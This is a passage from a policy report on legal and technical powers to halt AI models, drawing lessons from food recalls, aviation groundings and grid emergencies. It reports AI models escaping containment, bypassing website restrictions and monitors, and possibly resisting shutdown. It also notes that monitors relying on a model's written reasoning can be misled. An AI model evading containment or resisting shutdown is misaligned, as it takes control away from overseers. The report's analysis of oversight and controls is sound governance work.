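2. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to warn others who handle the food.
3. The company can have an informal hearing as soon as possible, and no later than two days after the order.
4. The FDA then orders a recall with a timetable, changes the order or cancels it.

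Only the FDA's commissioner can order or cancel a recall. The agency can limit the first order to particular places or markets if that would not endanger the public.

The FDA first ordered a recall in April 2018, seven years after it got the power. Triangle Pharmanaturals products containing kratom, a herbal stimulant, had tested positive for salmonella. An outbreak linked to kratom had made at least 87 people ill in 35 states, according to CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*. Triangle would not let inspectors see its records. On a Friday the FDA gave the company 24 hours to act, and when it got no response, it ordered the recall the following Monday, according to Associated Press' *FDA orders recall of salmonella-tainted herbal supplement* (2018).

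Mandatory recall orders have remained rare. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* reports no mandatory recall activity for fiscal year 2024. Companies usually have their own reasons to withdraw dangerous food, and the threat of an order may persuade those that don't.

But asking a company to recall food before ordering it to can waste time if officials do not set a deadline. A government inspector general examined 30 recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found two in which companies took 165 and 81 days to recall all affected products after the FDA learned of the problem, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. In later testimony, Jarmon (2018) said that the FDA had not always assessed the health hazard promptly, although its procedures require that assessment before a mandatory recall. The law's two-day limit starts only when the FDA issues an order, so it does not speed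 up the decision to issue one.

The FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) lists a company's failure to recall food voluntarily among the circumstances the agency may consider when deciding whether to order a recall. The FDA can issue an order after a company refuses, but it must still find that the food is probably dangerous. A similar rule for AI would let officials act against an uncooperative developer without treating its refusal as proof of danger.

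The recall law does not provide compensation for mistakes. During a salmonella outbreak, the FDA warned consumers to avoid certain tomatoes, then concluded that peppers were the likely source. The warning cost tomato producers an estimated $145 million, according to Food Safety News (2012). GAO, the congressional watchdog, found no case in which a compensation scheme had paid food producers for a mistaken recall or warning.

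The FDA still relies on warnings when companies refuse to recall food. In October 2026 it warned consumers about smoked sprats that a New York company had made without controls against botulism and refused to recall (Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026)). A warning is quick and leaves the choice to consumers, but it doesn't give the company the right to a hearing within two days, as a recall order would.

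### The safeguards compared

| | Aviation | Electricity | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | FAA head believes an emergency requires immediate action | President finds an actual or imminent grid emergency | Food is probably unsafe and would cause serious harm or death |
| Notice | Not required | Not required | Company gets a chance to act first |
| Duration | Until the FAA lifts the order | 15 days, renewable with a new presidential finding | No fixed limit |
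| Review | Appeals court, if someone sues within 60 days | Energy Department, then the courts | Informal hearing within two days, before the FDA |
| Compensation | None in the emergency provision | Some costs, if normal prices cannot cover them | None in the recall provision |
| Restoration | When the order is no longer necessary | On expiry, or earlier if the emergency and protective work are over | If the hearing shows inadequate grounds, the FDA cancels or changes the order |

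An early hearing can expose an order that was wrong from the start, for example because officials tested the wrong product, while an expiry date can end an order that was right at first but is no longer needed because the danger has passed. If both rules had applied, Anthropic could have had a hearing by 14 June 2026, and the order against its models would have lapsed on 27 June unless the president renewed it.

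The right deadline for a hearing depends on the product. When Congress gave the FDA power to recall cosmetics, it allowed 10 days for the hearing (FindLaw). For AI, two days might be enough to show that officials had misread a test, but not to determine how dangerous a new kind of jailbreak is.

None of the three laws requires officials to state in the first order exactly what would end that order, but federal railway law does. An emergency order under 49 USC 20104 must describe the danger and set out standards and procedures for getting relief. That would be a useful model for AI. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found none that fully sets out when a halted system may resume.

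### How far the comparison holds for AI

The FDA could find salmonella in Triangle's capsules without seeing the company's records, and another laboratory could repeat the test. Crash investigators had wreckage and satellite data that Boeing did not control. Officials can test a hosted AI model as an ordinary customer would, but they usually need the developer's help to test it without safeguards or see how others use it. There is also no agreed public test for when a model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to sell.

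The benefits of halting an AI model are also less certain. Contaminated food is dangerous to anyone who eats it, and passengers could fly on other planes while the MAX was grounded, but halting a model can leave cyber defenders worse off.

Aviation regulators also depend on manufacturers, so the contrast in evidence is not absolute. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the MAX. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the flight control system involved in both crashes. Years of inspections and agreed standards had not prevented the deception. By 13 March 2019, however, the FAA had evidence from outside the company.

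Supporters of an AI halt power can also reply that officials in all these fields act under uncertainty. The FAA grounded the MAX because its crashes might have shared a cause, and China grounded it with even less information. The food law requires only a reasonable probability of danger, and a president can declare a grid emergency before an attack has begun. If officials had to be certain, they couldn't use these powers in most emergencies.

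The 737 MAX grounding is a good reply to anyone who demands proof before a halt, but it is a weaker precedent for halting an AI model. The FAA was unsure why the planes had crashed, but it knew a crash would be serious because 346 people had already died. In June 2026, officials were unsure whether the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers any new abilities. The grid law is a closer match because it allows action before a danger has caused harm. It also has the shortest time limit of the three.

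Mark and Scher point out that the FAA exists because of a disaster, a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and argue that waiting for a disaster could be too late for AI that escapes human control. But acting before an accident means more mistakes like the one about tomatoes, which is a reason to keep the first order short and make officials defend it quickly.

A quick hearing is fair only if both sides can present evidence. The FDA usually has laboratory results or outbreak data before it issues an order. An AI agency might have a rival company's report and two days of its own tests, while the developer has the model, the logs and the engineers. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need for a halt. If they had that access before an emergency, a two-day hearing could test the government's case. Without it, officials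 would have to rely on the developer's account or their own suspicions.

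## Whether a halt order can stop a model in practice

A model can run on many computers at once, and several companies may control those computers. A halt order to the developer stops only the copies that the developer controls. The order's effect depends on who else runs the model, what its agents have already started, and whether anyone else has the weights.

| Where someone can stop the model | Who has to act | How quickly | What keeps running |
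|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Seconds to hours | Copies on other companies' servers |
| A cloud reseller's servers | The reseller | Depends on its contract and controls | The developer's own service and other resellers |
| One customer's account | The developer or reseller | Quickly, once someone identifies the account | Every other account |
| An agent's program | The customer or its cloud company | Quickly, if the customer notices the problem | The model itself, and tasks the program has already sent elsewhere |
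| Downloaded or stolen weights | Whoever holds the copy | No reliable way | Every other copy |

### Resellers, accounts and running agents

Many businesses use a model through a cloud company, which may run it in its own data centres and deal with the customers itself. The developer may then need the cloud company's help to carry out a halt order. Some customers install a model on their own systems. Anthropic cannot access Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, so only the Pentagon could switch off that copy.

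The law can make this worse by giving the duty to act to a company that may not run the model. Under the EU's AI Act, as Perez explains, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially changes it, takes over the original provider's legal duties. The original provider may still run the underlying model, but it owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help. The European Commission could still act against the model's developer under its separate powers over general-purpose models.

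Suspending a single account causes much less disruption, but the provider has to know which account is dangerous. An attacker can open another one, steal a customer's login or move to a rival's model.

Agents are harder to stop because they have two parts. The model produces requests, such as "send this email", and a separate program carries them out using the customer's passwords and software. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to order stock. If the developer cuts off the model, the program can still carry out requests it has already received. If the retailer shuts down the program, other customers can still use the model. If a supplier blocks the agent, the program may try another supplier. None of these steps cancels a payment that has already gone through.

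The program is usually the best place to stop one misbehaving agent, because cancelling its passwords works regardless of what the model produces. Cutting off the model works better against thousands of agents at once. A serious incident may require both, and Perez found no law that obliges the companies involved to stop an agent together. He proposes that they agree on a binding plan before deploying the agent.

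The response to the Conficker worm shows the risk of relying on voluntary cooperation. The worm began spreading across the internet in November 2008, and antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Stop commands also need protection from impostors. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A capable system might resist a genuine order to shut down, so the controls have to work without its cooperation.

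### OpenAI's autumn pause

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs on its own computers if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It checked each type of work before letting it resume.

In August OpenAI added a deadline for responding to alerts. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by roughly 20%. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect the model's real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*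 (2026) points out.

On 20 September an internal OpenAI model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot, apparently for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

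OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company said it would begin a new training run, with more measures to control the model's behaviour, rather than restart the one that had escaped. It also expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

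By November OpenAI had a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI also trains models offline and automatically stops any job if monitoring detects it reaching the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

A developer can therefore stop its own research jobs very quickly once it decides to. The decision takes much longer. If staff used all the time that the August rules allowed, the delay would be:

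30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

The switch accounts for about 1% of that hour, so earlier detection would save far more time than a faster switch. The September failure is also a reason to test shutdown systems regularly, as the British amendment on data centres would have required.

The 35-second figure covers research jobs on OpenAI's own systems. It does not measure how long it would take to stop the same model at a reseller, or to stop a customer's agent halfway through a task.

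### What has stopped harmful AI in the past

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, for cases in which an AI system was stopped. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using rules that Perez had written. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

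The other 241 cases mostly ended because an institution acted. Companies withdrew their products in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, someone could have acted but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, and Perez attributed the failure to a lack of legal authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. Legal authority was missing for COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it. Technology was missing in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when the car's software could not recognise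 a lorry in time to stop.

The pattern depends strongly on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Share of gaps that were legal |
|---|---|
| Economic | 92% |
| Societal | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Physical | 20% |

For agents and other systems that act with little supervision, only 14% of the gaps were legal. A new law would therefore do less to stop these systems unless it also required companies to build ways to stop them.

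The 80% share of incidents without a stop is fairly robust to disagreements between the two models. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and where doubts remained, Perez generally chose the answer that weakened his own argument. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. But the database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many in which someone quietly prevented the harm. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, so some of the incidents without a stop left little to stop.

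The division between legal and technical gaps is much less certain. The two models gave the same answer on whether a stop had been feasible only 60% of the time, and Perez has no measure of how often they agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. His rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar material as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five.

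Few of the incidents involve anything like a frontier model that can break into power grids. The result for agents is based on only 35 gaps. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. The study is good evidence that institutions often fail to stop harmful AI, but it is of little use for judging what would stop a dangerous frontier model.

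### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez's survey of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or ensure that it can be stopped. They are the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a California law on labelling AI content. The California law is far from an emergency halt, since it makes a provider cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output.

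Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation, and two of those don't ensure both the authority to order a stop and the technical ability to carry it out. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. The EU has a stop-button rule, but officials cannot order anyone to use the button. Vietnam's law is more complete, since developers must respond to a serious incident and officials can also demand a suspension.

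None of the seven covers the chips, the electricity supply or the servers on which a customer runs an agent. Perez wants emergency powers over cloud companies and others that control this infrastructure, and any use of them would require written reasons, a short time limit and conditions for resuming service. These powers would help when a developer could not or would not stop a model, though officials would have to avoid cutting off other customers who share the same machines.

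The count of seven understates what governments can do, because the survey leaves out general laws. The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export control, which is not among the 40. But a general law may not apply in a given case.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A halt order is weakest once someone outside the developer has the weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves more as it runs, so even an honest developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all.

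Regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Such a statement may be enough from a company that fears prosecution, but regulators cannot expect one from someone who has stolen a model.

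Open-weight and foreign models limit what even a successful halt can achieve. An American order can remove a hosted model from the market, but users can switch to a similar foreign one. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by only months, a halt that lasts longer than that may mainly affect people who obey the law. A halt can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, or if the danger comes from one model's behaviour rather than an ability that other models share.

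Officials also cannot halt an internal model that they do not know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes that breach mainly to a model the company used only internally. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, but the Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had twice delayed development earlier in the year because of problems in training. In each case, a government with the power to halt internal deployment could not have used it until the company disclosed the problem or someone else noticed it.

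### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they decided to do so in a few years' time. He argues that they have a much better chance of preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than of containing the model afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model can take only a few.

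He describes a system in which countries would ban training above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Governments could lose the option to set up such a system in four ways:

- **They lose track of the chips**, for example because smugglers move them or countries build secret stockpiles.
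- **The limit on training stops working**, because developers need less computing power or learn to spread the work across many small sites.
- **Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model**, after which officials have to watch every computer that could run it.
- **Politics gets in the way**, because people depend on AI, companies lobby against limits or rival countries refuse inspections.

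The second danger could arrive quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same chips working for the same time could produce its equivalent in two years with

100,000 / 3² ≈ 11,000 chips, or 100,000 / 60² ≈ 28 chips

Inspectors could probably find the first group of chips, but the second would fit in a small room. The range is too wide to help a government much in deciding how long it can wait.

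Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. Governments can resist pressure from companies or persuade a reluctant country to accept inspections, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo an advance in training methods or the release of a dangerous model. He also thinks there may be no clear sign before the last chance to act passes. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, limiting the spread of chip-making equipment, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and starting talks between the United States and China.

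Barnett describes the costs of these steps today as relatively small, but some would be substantial. He suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make the chips easier to track but leave start-ups and universities more dependent on a few cloud companies. He also favours building location checks into new chips, and other researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly reauthorises them. Foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust such chips if the US government controlled the reauthorisation.

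The plan also addresses a greater danger than those that prompted the orders and requests of 2026. Limits on future training would not stop GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose weights are already public. Barnett's point about copying still applies in both cases, so a government that wants to be able to halt a model has to protect the weights before it needs to issue the order.

### Alternatives to a full shutdown

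Officials often have milder options than taking a model away from everyone:

| Measure | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | The model acts dangerously on its own, or nobody yet understands the danger | Defenders and ordinary users lose the model too |
| Throttling | An attack needs many hours of work or many agents | A few answers may be enough to do harm |
| Removing one function | The danger comes from one ability or tool | A jailbreak may bring the function back |
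| Limiting users | Trusted users need the model and strangers might misuse it | Someone may steal or share access |

Throttling a model gives defenders more time to notice an attack. An attack that takes 10 hours at full speed would take 100 hours at a tenth of the speed, almost four days longer. Throttling would not help if the attacker needed only one piece of working code, and it also slows defenders who use the same model unless the provider exempts them.

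Removing a function can be very effective when it cuts off a tool. A model without internet access cannot attack a website, whatever a user asks it to do. OpenAI cut off tools in July when it paused research runs that used certain ones but let other work continue. Removing knowledge or skill is harder, because the provider usually has to rely on filters. If the emergency began with a jailbreak that beats the existing filters, officials should want evidence that the new ones work before they choose this option.

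Limiting who could use the model would have suited the June case better than the shutdown that followed the order, since the reported jailbreak concerned the safeguards on the public version. A full shutdown makes more sense when the model itself is out of control, because a list of trusted users does not protect against a model that ignores its instructions. Inspectors can also confirm more easily that a service has stopped answering than that it has lost one ability. Officials could begin with a full shutdown for a few hours and move to a narrower measure once they understood the problem.

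### Keeping hospitals and businesses running

Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous. Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order, which can cause the leak that the shutdown was meant to prevent. A hospital that uses a model to triage emergency patients faces a similar risk if the model goes offline during a busy night.

Hospitals, banks and electricity companies in the United States have to plan for computer failures, but Perez found that the rules do not require them to be able to operate without AI. He proposes requiring them to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption. A hospital would have to be able to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorise payments and a water company to keep water flowing. Regulators in each field would set the level. The authority that issues halt orders would also need a plan, in case its staff depended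 on the model they were stopping.

An older version of the same model is the easiest backup, but it may share the fault or fall under the same order. A model from another developer is less likely to have either problem, but staff would have to test it beforehand because it may respond differently. Paper procedures do not depend on any provider, but they are slow and work only if staff practise them. Small organisations would struggle to pay for any of these, just as they struggle to install patches.

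Perez also suggests limiting what an agent can do before anyone has time to intervene. A bank could hold large transfers for a short period, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. Offline copies would protect essential records even if an agent went wrong before a halt order arrived. Delays should apply only to actions that could do serious harm, and not where waiting is itself dangerous, as it might be in an operating theatre.

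With better backups, officials could also order a halt on weaker evidence, and so sooner, because an unnecessary halt would do less harm. The 5% threshold for blocking a release assumed that a wrongful release does 20 times as much damage as a wrongful delay. The same threshold can be applied to halting a model already in use. If backups halved the harm from an unnecessary halt, the threshold would fall to 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%.
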